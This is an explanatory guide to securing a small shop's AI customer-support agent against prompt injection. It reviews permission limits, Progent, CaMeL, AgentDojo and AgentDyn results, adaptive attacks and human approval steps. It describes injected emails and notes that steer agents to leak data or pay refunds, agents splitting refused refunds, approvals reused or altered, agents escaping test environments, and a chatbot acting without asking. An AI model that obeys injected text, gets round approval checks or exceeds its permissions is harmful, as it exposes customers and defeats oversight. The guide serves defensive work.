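Someone also has to accept the doubts that remain. David C wants the people who own the risk to understand that no product or appliance will remove prompt injection entirely. The journalist Elizabeth Greenberg reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to define who is responsible before they connect an agent to real systems or data. Those people should be able to intervene. In a small shop, the owner may be the person responsible.

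The Australian Signals Directorate acknowledges that existing evaluations of agents can be sensitive to minor changes of wording and only partly capture real conditions. An assurance case that relies on a model's test scores has the same weaknesses. Using refused look-ups as evidence largely avoids them, which is a good reason to write as many claims as possible in a form that refused look-ups can support.

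### The lethal trifecta

Two published rules offer a quicker way to check whether a design is dangerous. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", uses "lethal trifecta" to describe an agent that combines three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that tell the agent to send the private data out. The theft fails if any of the three capabilities is missing. The shop's agent has all three, since it looks up orders, reads strangers' emails and sends replies.

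Willison supports the rule with 17 reported attacks on real products between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel through which the data left. This is decent evidence that the combination of all three capabilities is exploitable and that removing one of them stops a known attack. It doesn't measure how often such agents are harmed, because nobody knows how many went unharmed.

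A single tool can supply the whole combination. Willison's example is GitHub's official connector for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models. It could read public issues that anyone could have filed, open private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed changes to code) that exposed what it found. An operator who only counts an agent's tools would miss this.

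The trifecta covers only data theft. If the shop's agent lost its outgoing email and every other outside channel but could still issue refunds, it would pass the trifecta test, but an attacker could still take money by sending it an email with injected instructions.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to harmful actions. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

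- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as an account balance. A session is one run with its own context window, which is the text the model works from. An agent that needs all three properties within one session must not operate autonomously and must be supervised through human approval or another reliable check.

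| Version of the shop's agent | Untrusted input | Sensitive access | Changes or sends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first described | Yes | Yes | Yes | Needs supervision |
| Drafts replies and refunds for staff to approve | Yes | Yes | Only after approval | Within the rule |
| Acts on requests that staff write | No | Yes | Yes | Within the rule |
| Answers general questions from the public returns policy | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Disputed |

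The drafting version keeps most of the agent's usefulness, but it depends on staff reading the drafts. Meta describes the reduction in severity as deterministic, which is fair when the operator has removed a capability. The reduction can't be deterministic when it depends on human approval, because people may confirm a warning blindly, as Meta warns. The version that acts on staff requests stays within the rule only if staff write the requests themselves, since pasting in the customer's email would reintroduce untrusted text.

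Starting a new session doesn't always clear the untrusted text either. If the agent saves a note based on an email in the order record, it will read that note as the shop's own data in the next session. In its example of an internal coding agent, Meta filters data by who originally wrote it. The shop would need a similar filter for stored notes.

A dispute about the Rule of Two affects the version that answers general questions. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, praised the rule but objected that untrusted input combined with the power to change state can do harm even without private data. Meta's diagram had labelled that combination "safe". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that sensitive access covers every system that matters for security, so an agent without it can act only where it can do little damage, such as in a sandbox. Meta then changed the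 label to "lower risk". On Ayzenberg's reading, an agent that sends customers mail under the shop's name probably has sensitive access, and the shop should supervise it.

### Agents that need all three

An obvious objection to the rules is that they forbid much of what people want agents for. Willison himself calls access to private data one of the most common purposes of tools. Bowley argues in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* that people don't yet appreciate how far the combination restricts the use of agents. His examples include customer records as private data and customer emails as untrusted input, both of which are present in the shop's case.

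Meta answers that an agent may have all three if someone supervises it, or may have them at different times. An agent could browse the web without access to internal systems, then switch irreversibly to a mode where it has that access but can't communicate externally. Any injection it picked up on the web would still be in its context, but the agent could no longer send data out. Meta concedes that this won't suit some uses, such as background processes where human approval is disruptive or ineffective. It is researching whether other AI agents could supervise instead, but having one model check another is a less certain barrier than removing a capability.

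The shop can also narrow a property without removing it. David C recommends a principle from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. While reading an email, the shop's agent could then do only what the sender could do on the shop's website, which is to view their own orders and ask for a refund. Formally, the agent still has all three properties, but an attacker could reach only their own private data. This seems the best of these options for a support inbox, if the shop can establish who the sender is. Anyone can forge the sender's address on an email, so replies should go only to the address on the order.

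Models may have improved since both rules appeared in 2025, but 300 well-made hostile emails a month would still compromise even Claude Opus 5 about every seven weeks. The shop could absorb a £30 refund each time, but not the release of its customer list. The Rule of Two treats access to one order and access to the whole database alike, so it works as a first screen, and the shop needs the list of losses to separate the two cases.

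### What official bodies ask for

The main official documents from the past year are all advisory.

| Document | What it recommends before deployment | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA and others (2026) | A threat model, explicit prohibitions, human approval for high-impact actions, and low-risk tasks only | No measurements |
| David C's post for the NCSC (2025) | Limits that software outside the model enforces, risk owners who understand what remains, and logging | Links to research, but no success rates |

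The NSA (2026), one of the American partners, classes the joint guidance as a Cybersecurity Information Sheet. In its document, the Australian Signals Directorate describes the material as general and disclaims liability for any loss from relying on it. The shop's binding duties come from other sources, mainly data-protection law and its contracts with payment providers. A customer or insurer could also make one of these documents binding by writing it into a contract with the shop.

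The NCSC added interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had sanctioned. The advice recommends sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Formal guidance will eventually replace it, so operators should expect to revisit any checklist based on it.

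The joint guidance refers operators to OWASP, a non-profit software-security foundation, and other bodies for lists of risks. Its suggested reading includes OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026 and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. Both are voluntary. A list of risks helps operators notice attacks they had forgotten, but it doesn't show how well any remedy works. CAISI's published measurements show how vulnerable agents are, but not how much a given precaution helps.

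The agencies and David C all want tight privileges, records of what the agent does, and designs that assume some attacks will succeed. They differ on which agents an operator should deploy. On a plain reading, the shop's agent fails the Australian Signals Directorate's low-risk, non-sensitive test because it handles names and addresses. David C's test is whether the system's security can tolerate the remaining risk, and the shop might pass it by narrowing the agent's access.

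The joint guidance and David C also differ on how far to rely on the model. The guidance says agents should consider how trustworthy each data source is, and recommends filters for prompt injection. David C prioritizes limits outside the model and is wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because attackers have endless ways to rephrase. His advice is safer for an unattended agent, since a hijacked model can't be relied on to weigh its sources.

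The joint guidance contains more than a hundred recommended practices, with no overall ranking and no estimate of how much risk each removes. Few operators could adopt all of them at once. The shop can use its list of losses to choose among them, starting with the practices that protect customer data.

### Using something other than an agent

After this exercise, an operator may reasonably decide against using an agent. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC's interim advice begins with how much autonomy a system needs. The Australian Signals Directorate goes further and suggests that organisations consider reducing or eliminating low-value processes, which may carry less risk than automating them with an agent. If checking a £5 damage claim costs the shop more than £5, it could pay such claims without checking them, up to a limit per customer.

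A system in which ordinary software follows fixed steps is often the better choice. For example, a customer signs in, picks an order and reports the damage. The software checks the delivery date and price, pays small refunds and sends the rest to staff. A language model can help by reading the customer's message and assigning it to one of five categories. If an attacker hijacks the model, it can pick the wrong category, but the software still applies the same checks to any refund.

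Fixed steps are less flexible than an agent. An email that asks for a refund, a change of address and a corrected invoice fits no category, so staff have to deal with it. The shop can estimate how often this happens by sorting a month of its own mail. An agent would add risk for little gain if nearly all the mail fits the fixed steps. If much of it doesn't, the shop could sensibly start with the version that drafts replies and refunds for approval.

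Some agents should not be deployed at all. David C writes that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. Suppose the shop's order software can't restrict look-ups to one customer, so customers' addresses are protected only if the model behaves as intended. The shop should not give the agent access to order records until the supplier changes the software, however well the model scores in tests.

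## Limiting what the agent can reach and do

Operators limit an agent's permissions to reduce its blast radius, the most damage a hijacked agent could do with the access it has. They follow the principle of least privilege, giving the agent only the access its task needs.

Suppose the shop buys a ready-made agent that comes with eight tools by default. It can read incoming email, search the whole mailbox, send email, query the order database, edit orders, issue refunds, browse the web, and run code to open attachments. One permanent password covers all eight tools. An attacker who hijacks this agent can copy 40,000 customers' addresses, redirect parcels, and empty the refund budget. The shop can remove most of that danger in eight steps, without changing the model.

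### Rules in the prompt and rules in software

The shop can have the harness compare the order number in each tool call with a list of the sender's orders. The wording of an attacker's email can't change the result, because the email isn't one of the check's inputs. Writing "never look up other customers' orders" in the agent's instructions is less reliable. The model would probably follow that rule most of the time, but it reads the rule in the same input as the attacker's email and may follow the email instead.

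*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares such checks to a reference monitor, a term from the 1970s for a component that must check every access to a system, resist tampering, and be small enough for someone to verify. An attacker can beat a filter with wording that it misses, but beating a reference monitor requires reaching the goal through actions that the rules already permit or finding a flaw in the monitor itself. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on this principle, but the distinction doesn't depend on their data.

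### Steps 1 and 2: remove tools, then separate reading from writing

The shop goes through a month of mail and lists the tools each reply needed. It then removes the agent's mailbox search, order editing and web browsing tools and leaves address changes to staff, so a hijacked agent can no longer redirect a parcel.

AgentDojo includes an automatic version of this step, called the tool filter. Before the agent reads any outside content, the model picks the tools that the user's task needs, and the harness withholds the rest. Debenedetti and colleagues found that this cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%. In a separate comparison of attack wordings, the strongest version of their standard attack succeeded in 47.7% of cases with no defence.

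The filter worked mainly because many user tasks only read data, while the attacker's goal involved writing, such as sending an email. It failed when the agent couldn't know in advance which tools it would need. It also failed when the task's own tools were enough for the attack, as they were in 17% of the test cases. The shop has this second problem with every refund request, since an honest refund and a fraudulent one use the same tools.

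The second step therefore splits the agent in two. One model, which has no tools, reads the email and fills in a form with an order number, one of five categories and one of a few reasons. A second model, which can call tools, receives the form but not the email. The form has no free-text field, because an injection could pass through it.

In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) tested a similar split on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. They collected 649 attacks that had succeeded against a single agent and replayed them against other designs. When the agent was split, two attacks (0.31%) succeeded. When a single agent received outside text converted to a structured format, 14.18% succeeded. With both measures, none did. The researchers work for a security vendor. Nobody adapted the attacks to the new design, so the last result applies only to those 649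 attacks.

With the split in place, an email that hijacks the shop's reading model can make it fill in the form wrongly, such as by reporting an intact kettle as broken. But the acting model still reads delivery notes and gift messages in the order records, so the shop should assume that someone will eventually hijack it too.

### Step 3: use the customer's rights, and only briefly

In the third step, the shop replaces the permanent password with short-lived credentials. The harness matches each email to a customer account and requests a credential that gives access only to that customer's orders and expires after ten minutes. The harness attaches the credential to tool calls itself, so the model never sees it and can't copy it into a reply.

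This step reduces the records the agent can reach from 40,000 customers' to one customer's. The credential's short lifetime protects against someone stealing it from a log or a backup and using it later. It doesn't help against an attack that finishes within the ten minutes.

Little experimental evidence supports this step. According to *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), several prominent designs for restricting agents do not evaluate the chain of credentials behind an action. The argument for short-lived credentials is based on experience with ordinary software, where they are standard practice, and nothing about a language model makes them less useful.

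### Steps 4 and 5: constrain the arguments, and refuse by default

A tool call consists of a tool's name and its arguments, such as a recipient or an amount. The shop's rules for both could fit in a small table:

| Tool | The harness runs the call only if |
|---|---|
| Look up an order | The order belongs to the customer whose email is open |
| Issue a refund | The order belongs to that customer, nobody has refunded it, the amount is no more than the price, and the daily and monthly totals are under their limits |
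| Send an email | The recipient is the address on the order, and the text has no links or images |
| Open an attachment | The file came with the current email |
| Anything else | Never |

The last row is the fifth step, which helps when the agent's tools change. If the supplier's next update adds a tool that exports customer lists, the agent can't use it until someone at the shop writes a rule for it. If the shop had written a list of forbidden actions instead, the agent could have used the new tool immediately.

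*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that applies rules of this kind to every tool call. The rules can compare numbers, check whether a value is on a list and match text against a pattern. The system checks rules that forbid a call before those that allow it, and blocks the call if no rule applies. By default, it returns an error message with the reason for blocking a call, so the agent can continue with the legitimate part of the task.

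### Steps 6 and 7: isolate code and close the network

When a tool runs code, no simple rule on its arguments can establish what the code will do, so the operator has to restrict the environment it runs in. The shop opens each attachment in a virtual machine that contains only that file, has no credentials, and can't connect to the shop's other systems. The harness deletes the machine afterwards. Any text that comes out is still outside content, so it goes to the reading model.

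*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) lists sandboxing among the practices every agent should adopt as far as possible. A small shop might do better to remove the agent's code tool and have staff open the few attachments that matter.

In the seventh step, the shop lets the agent's machine connect only to the mail server, the order system, the payment provider and the model's provider. A firewall on separate equipment should enforce this limit, because hijacked code could change settings on its own machine. The limit should also cover domain name look-ups, which can carry small amounts of data out. Data can still leak through an allowed destination if outsiders can open accounts there. If the shop allowed a public file-sharing site, an attacker could have the agent upload files to their own account.

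### Step 8: check that the isolation holds

In 2026, AI agents at several laboratories reached outside systems because test environments were misconfigured, so an operator should test its isolation as well as reading the settings. From inside the agent's environment, someone at the shop tries to do things that should fail:

- connect to an unlisted address that the shop controls
- look up one invented customer's order during another's session
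- use an expired credential
- call a tool that the shop has removed

The tester also makes one permitted request of each kind. Otherwise, an environment whose network cable has come loose would pass every test.

The tester needs to confirm that every tool goes through the check. Progent can run as a proxy, a separate program between an existing agent and its tools, so the operator doesn't have to change the agent's code. Shi and colleagues warn that the proxy can't protect the agent's built-in tools that bypass it. The shop's code tool could easily be one of these. An update to the product, the harness or the firewall can undo the isolation, so the shop should repeat the checks after every update.

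### What a hijacked agent could still do

| After this step | Worst a hijacked agent could do |
|---|---|
| Default installation | Copy every customer's records, redirect parcels, empty the refund budget, run code on the shop's network |
| 1. Remove tools | The same, without redirecting parcels through the order tool |
| 2. Separate reading from writing | The same as after step 1, but the attacker needs to get text into an order record |
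| 3. Use the customer's rights | Expose or refund one customer's orders, run code on the shop's network |
| 4 and 5. Constrain arguments, refuse by default | Pay undeserved refunds within the limits, send a customer a misleading reply, run code on the shop's network |
| 6 and 7. Isolate code, limit the network | Pay undeserved refunds within the limits, send a customer a misleading reply |

Until the sixth step is complete, the improvements from the earlier steps are fragile, because code that runs freely on the shop's network may be able to reach the order database without going through the harness. An operator that can't isolate a code tool should remove it in the first step.

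The last row describes harm that permissions can't prevent, because it uses access that the task needs. The harness can confirm that a refund goes to the right card and doesn't exceed the price, but it can't verify whether the kettle was broken. In an example from Shi and colleagues, an attacker persuades an agent to favour one product among several valid options, and every tool call is legitimate. Their design, like most of this kind, also excludes attacks that only change what the agent writes. The shop can lower its refund limits or require a person's approval for riskier refunds.

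### Progent: rules written for each task

Handwritten rules suit the shop because its agent does one job. A general assistant may get a new job every few minutes, and rules that suit one job will be too loose or too strict for the next. Progent therefore has a language model write the rules for each job and revise them as the agent gathers more information.

In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to carry out a to-do list that Alice emailed. The first policy allows only a search for Alice's email. One task on the list is to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes also allowing the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes allowing posts only to that name.

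These revisions are risky because the model bases them on content that an attacker may have written. Progent compares each proposed policy with the current one using an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

meaning that it allows nothing the old policy refused. Any other revision is an expansion and needs approval. The agent's permissions therefore can't grow unless someone approves the change, or has chosen a setting that approves changes automatically.

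Shi and colleagues tested Progent using GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the policies. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), a test with ten kinds of agent, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. The researchers left out two AgentDojo attacks that they considered outside Progent's scope, and corrected the scoring of a third attack by hand.

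Those results come from a setting that approved every expansion to imitate a careless user. The solver couldn't reject anything, so the low rates depended on the rules the model wrote and on how well it resisted the injections when revising them. Other settings on AgentDojo separate these two effects better. Keeping the first policy unchanged gave an attack success rate of 2.5%. Refusing all expansions was the safest automatic setting, and having a person review the first policy and every expansion lowered the rate to 0%. Only 6% of revisions were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few to read.

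The shop can't copy this arrangement directly. Progent derives its first policy from the task request, on the assumption that whoever wrote the request is honest. In a support inbox the request is the customer's email, so an attacker would in effect be requesting their own permissions. The shop needs fixed rules, which Progent also supports and the generated rules cannot override.

### CaMeL: a plan that outside text cannot change

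CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the approach with a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. An attacker might have planted an injection in a calendar entry, telling the assistant to email the schedule to a stranger.

1. The first model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that reads today's calendar, asks a second model to format the result, and emails that to John Doe.
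2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line and stores the calendar entries. The first model never sees them.
3. The interpreter passes the entries to the second model, which has no tools. The injection may fool this model, but the model can only return text.
4. The interpreter has kept a label on the text that records where it came from and who may read it. Before it sends the email, it checks the label against the operator's rules.
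5. The email goes to John Doe.

The attack fails because the program specified the recipient before the calendar was opened. The attacker can still change the email's content, for example by inserting a false meeting. The labels matter more when the recipient also comes from outside data, as when the user asks to send the schedule to whoever organized the three o'clock meeting.

Narisetty and colleagues report that, in its published results, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It blocked every injection of the kinds it was built to stop, but used nearly three times as many tokens. For many operators, that protection would be worth a drop of seven percentage points in tasks solved, though this depends heavily on the tasks.

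The CaMeL paper also demonstrates two ways of leaking data past the system. Both are side channels, in which an attacker infers a secret from a program's behaviour without receiving a copy. For instance, if a program sends a message only when a private file contains a certain name, the message's arrival reveals that the name is there, and labels that follow copied data will miss the leak.

### Six design patterns

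Beurer-Kellner and colleagues place CaMeL among six patterns based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Pick the wrong action, if it is in the request |
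| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Alter the content of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer for its own document |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools directs a model without tools, and handles the second one's output only by reference | Falsify that output |
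| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Alter the data the program handles |
| Context-minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the first action |

The researchers apply the patterns to ten kinds of agent. For a customer-service chatbot, they recommend the action-selector and context-minimisation patterns. In the shop's version, the model would turn the email into a choice of action, and the harness would delete the email before a model wrote the reply. This design is very close to the split in the second step and resembles the fixed-step software that the shop considered instead of an agent. A well-restricted agent differs less from ordinary software as its task becomes more predictable.

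The paper argues from the structure of each design and doesn't measure attack success. According to the paper, general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so every pattern gives up some flexibility.

Later work mostly develops the same separation. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the split between planning and execution as a common pattern. *Twin Agent* (2026) observes that successful attacks on the strongest models seem to need fairly long injections, so its design compresses what passes between the two sides. That could work well for now, but it would become less effective if attackers found shorter injections that worked.

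### What happens on less predictable tasks

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. A defence that holds the agent to its first plan therefore loses little on that test. The paper introduces a harder test with 60 tasks, all of which require replanning. The agent has 33 tools on average, compared with 20 in AgentDojo, and the tasks take about twice as many steps. Outside content in the new test also includes helpful instructions, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first.

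With GPT-4o as the agent, the results were:

| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |

DRIFT makes a plan at the start and then has a model judge whether later departures from it fit the user's request. CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, because its program can't include steps that the model writing it didn't foresee. *DRIFT* (2025) had already reported that CaMeL completed none of the six open-ended tasks in AgentDojo. The tool filter removed tools at the start that the agent later needed. Progent's policy-writing model struggled to assign permissions among so many tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked nearly everything useful.

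The low attack success rates are less impressive than they look, because the restrictions also stopped agents from doing much legitimate work. The drop in completed tasks may be somewhat overstated for operators with staff available to confirm actions, because the researchers told the agents not to ask for confirmation. Progent did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which completed 25.0% of tasks with it and 51.7% with no defense. Three of the researchers also designed DRIFT, the best performer of the four restrictions, but the explanation for the others' failures is still convincing.

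The shop's damage claims resemble the predictable tasks in AgentDojo. An email that makes several different requests is more like the tasks in AgentDyn, and an agent with tight permissions will be unable to handle it fully. The shop can pass such emails to staff. An operator that wants a general assistant for its employees has no comparable option, and would have to give up either much of the assistant's usefulness or much of the protection.

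### Attackers who adapt to the restrictions

Most of the figures so far come from attacks that predate the defence. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to improve injections over six rounds, telling it only how often each version succeeded. They tested ten defences on five models, with further checks on a sixth.

Five defences had held off the fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, and the search raised the attack success rate against all of them except Progent, where 7.7% of attacks still succeeded. Against DRIFT, the success rate more than doubled, from 2.6% to 6.4% on that model and from 3.9% to 9.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers attribute this to DRIFT's use of a model to judge instructions, since an attacker can search for wording that the model will accept. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced usefulness the most on four of the five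 models.

The attacks worked best when the user left the choice of action to outside content, as in "do everything on my to-do list". On undefended GPT-4o-mini, the fixed attack succeeded in 87.5% of these cases, compared with 43.3% and 63.9% for the two kinds of request in which the user named the action. Progent and DRIFT kept the rate at or below 11% for every kind of request, because their policies for open-ended requests often allowed only reading. A support agent that answers whatever messages arrive almost always lets outside content determine its actions, so restrictions help it more than they help an assistant with precise instructions.

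Narisetty and colleagues ran a smaller adaptive test on Progent, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They wrote an attack meant to make the policy-writing model treat the harmful action as already authorised. It was slightly less effective than the standard attack, possibly because the milder wording also made the agent less likely to follow the instruction. The paper isn't peer reviewed, and it covers one attack design on a weak model.

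The four studies of Progent agree much better on security than on cost:

| Study and test | Attack success rate, undefended | With Progent | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | Little change |
| Narisetty and colleagues, part of AgentDojo | 25.8% | 4.2% (2.6% adaptive) | Under attack, tasks completed fell from 45.2% to 27.1% |
| Ma and colleagues, AgentDojo, adaptive | 52.4% | 7.7% | Loss of up to 7 percentage points |
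| Li and colleagues, AgentDyn | 37.8% | 1.7% | With no attack, tasks completed fell from 53.3% to 6.7% |

Much of the variation in the effect on performance probably comes from how well the model writes the policies and how predictable the tasks are. Narisetty and colleagues had the small Qwen model write the policies, and Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task in their setup. An operator can't assume the "little change" in the first row and should measure the effect on its own tasks.

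None of the four studies tested an attacker who had read the policy and planned an attack using only permitted actions. Narisetty and colleagues name this as the next experiment. All four studies ran in simulated environments. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to real agent software, including LangChain and OpenHands, and kept attack success near 1%, but the accounts and money were invented. These studies therefore don't show how often restricted agents are breached in production.

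### Who writes the rules, and how they go wrong

A good rule needs input from both the shop's manager, who knows which refunds are legitimate, and the supplier's engineer, who knows what the refund tool accepts. If the engineer writes it alone, it may allow whatever the tool can do, while the manager may not know that the tool accepts a second, optional card number. The person who accepted the remaining risk in the assurance case should approve the finished rules and any later change that loosens them.

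Rules that are too tight are easy to notice because the log fills with refused calls and customers complain. The danger is that a staff member who is tired of the complaints may stop them by replacing a precise rule with a general one.

Nobody complains about rules that are too broad, because every legitimate task still succeeds, but an attack may succeed too. For example, a pattern meant to match the shop's own email domain might also match a longer domain that an attacker has registered. The shop can find these errors by sending requests that should fail, as in the eighth step. It can also remove any permissions the agent has not used in the past three months.

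A rule can become outdated when the tool it governs changes. Suppose the shop's rule checks only the refund amount, and the supplier adds a "goodwill credit" option to the refund tool. The agent can now issue credits of any size through a tool the shop has already approved. Refusal by default blocks new tools, but it blocks new arguments to approved tools only if the rules also reject arguments they don't list.

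Automatically written policies also have faults. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes handwritten Progent policies as error-prone, but warns that hostile text in a tool's result may lead the automatic update to relax them. A request for wider permissions straight after the agent has read outside content is a warning sign, and a person should review both the request and the content. On ASB, most failures of generated policies involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues thought a person would also struggle to tell these tools apart without already knowing which to trust. Handwritten rules that included this information brought the attack success rate on ASB to 0%.

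Designs that label data by its source depend on someone getting the labels right. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the deployed form of one such design, FIDES, treats data with a missing label as trusted. If the shop used it and labelled incoming emails as outside content but forgot the delivery notes, the notes would count as trusted. Nothing would fail in normal use, so to find the gap the shop would have to go back to its inventory and check that each field a stranger can fill in has a label.

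## Asking a person to confirm risky actions

Permissions can't stop a hijacked agent from paying an undeserved refund within the limits, but a staff member might, for example by noticing that the customer's photo shows a different kettle from the one the shop sold. A confirmation step gives staff that chance by holding a tool call until a person approves or refuses it.

Reviewers sometimes need to know what the agent did earlier to judge a request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Text hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file and then ask to send it to the auditor. The agent is allowed to use the email tool, the user has approved the auditor, and the file name looks ordinary.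 The request breaks the user's instruction only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier. A reviewer can refuse it if the approval prompt shows where the file's contents came from.

### Which actions need approval

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends that software first block forbidden actions, then allow low-risk ones, and send the rest to a person. The operator sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage a wrong one would do. The operator should also consider whether an action reaches people outside the organisation, since nobody can recall an email after an outsider has read it.

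The shop's version could look like this:

| Action | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| Look up the sender's order, or send a standard acknowledgement | Runs it |
| Refund up to £30 on a customer's first claim | Waits 24 hours, then pays |
| Refund more than £30, or pay a repeat claim | Waits for one staff member |
| Refund more than £150 | Waits for two staff members |
| Send a reply in the agent's own words | Waits for one staff member |
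| Refund to a different card | Refuses |

The last row has no approval option because the shop never has a good reason to take that action, and a tired reviewer might approve it.

An operator can also ask for approval of a whole plan before the agent starts. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists plan previews among the practical forms of oversight, along with confirming single steps and letting a person pause the agent or take over. People seem to review plans more carefully than single steps. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent, Claude Code, reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of them probably reject a plan because they want a different solution, so the 39% is weak evidence about security. The agent also usually writes its plan before it reads the hostile content, so the shop would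 still need to check the final action.

### Who decides when to ask

The model can decide when to ask, as it did in Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI launched in January 2025. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* listed confirmation prompts before critical actions among its safeguards. In *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, Willison (2025) published the instructions behind them, which Johann Rehberger had obtained. Under these instructions, the model had to ask before the final step of any task with outside effects, such as a purchase, a deletion or a message, but not before intermediate steps such as adding an item to a cart. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* adds that the agent handed control to the user to enter passwords and payment details. When a newer model, o3, replaced the original, OpenAI kept the confirmations and required a "Watch Mode" on high-risk sites such as email.

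Under this arrangement, protection depends on how often the agent asks before a harmful action and how often the person then refuses:

share of harmful actions stopped = asking rate × refusal rate

If an agent asks before 90% of harmful actions and the reviewer refuses half of those requests, the confirmation step stops 45% of harmful actions. An agent that usually asks during ordinary tasks may ask less often during an attack, because the injected text can include a claim that the user has already agreed.

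The shop should therefore have fixed code in the harness decide when to ask for confirmation. The harness will then ask every time the agent tries a listed action, as long as the agent can't reach the same tools another way. A tester can check this by sending a £90 refund straight to the harness and seeing whether it waits for approval.

A commercial agent's permission settings don't guarantee that it will ask before acting. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot sometimes acted without asking when set to "Needs approval", for example by creating an email draft. It explained that it had inferred permission from the request. In ChatGPT's agent mode, they found no way to set permissions for the remote browser, and the agent opened Gmail there without asking, although the same action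 needed approval in the ordinary chat. Both products may have changed since, so an operator should trigger each risky action once on the current version to check whether an approval prompt appears.

### Who answers, and what happens next

In consumer products, the user confirms risky actions. The shop can't rely on this, because its agent's user is whoever sent the email, and that person may be an attacker requesting a fraudulent refund. The reviewer has to be someone at the shop who knows the refund policy and has the authority to reject a refund.

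If nobody answers the request in time, the harness should treat it as refused. It can then send the customer a standard message saying that staff will reply the next working day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar approach. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. If no person is available to ask, the process ends.

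An agent may keep trying after a person refuses an action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, observes that agents are designed to look for another way after a denial. That helps when a coding agent has chosen a poor command, but a hijacked agent could respond to a refused £90 refund by splitting it into three of £30. The shop can close the session after one refusal and pass the email to staff.

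An approval must also match the action that the harness actually runs. *Approval Laundering* (2026) catalogues ways the two can differ in coding agents, for example when arguments change after approval or another agent reuses an old approval. The paper proposes a signed token that ties an approval to its details. In replays of 118 recorded runs, the token stopped one agent from using another's approval and blocked the tested form of reuse across sessions. It did not solve the problem of changed arguments or of approvals that were too broad to begin with.

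With only a few tools, the shop has a simpler option. The harness saves the exact call, including the order, card and amount, and shows these details to the reviewer. After approval, the harness runs the saved call once, and the model cannot change it.

### What the reviewer sees

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the display matters. They assigned 80 volunteers to four displays, 20 to each. Every participant judged 12 requests, half of them hostile.

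| What the reviewer saw | Hostile requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
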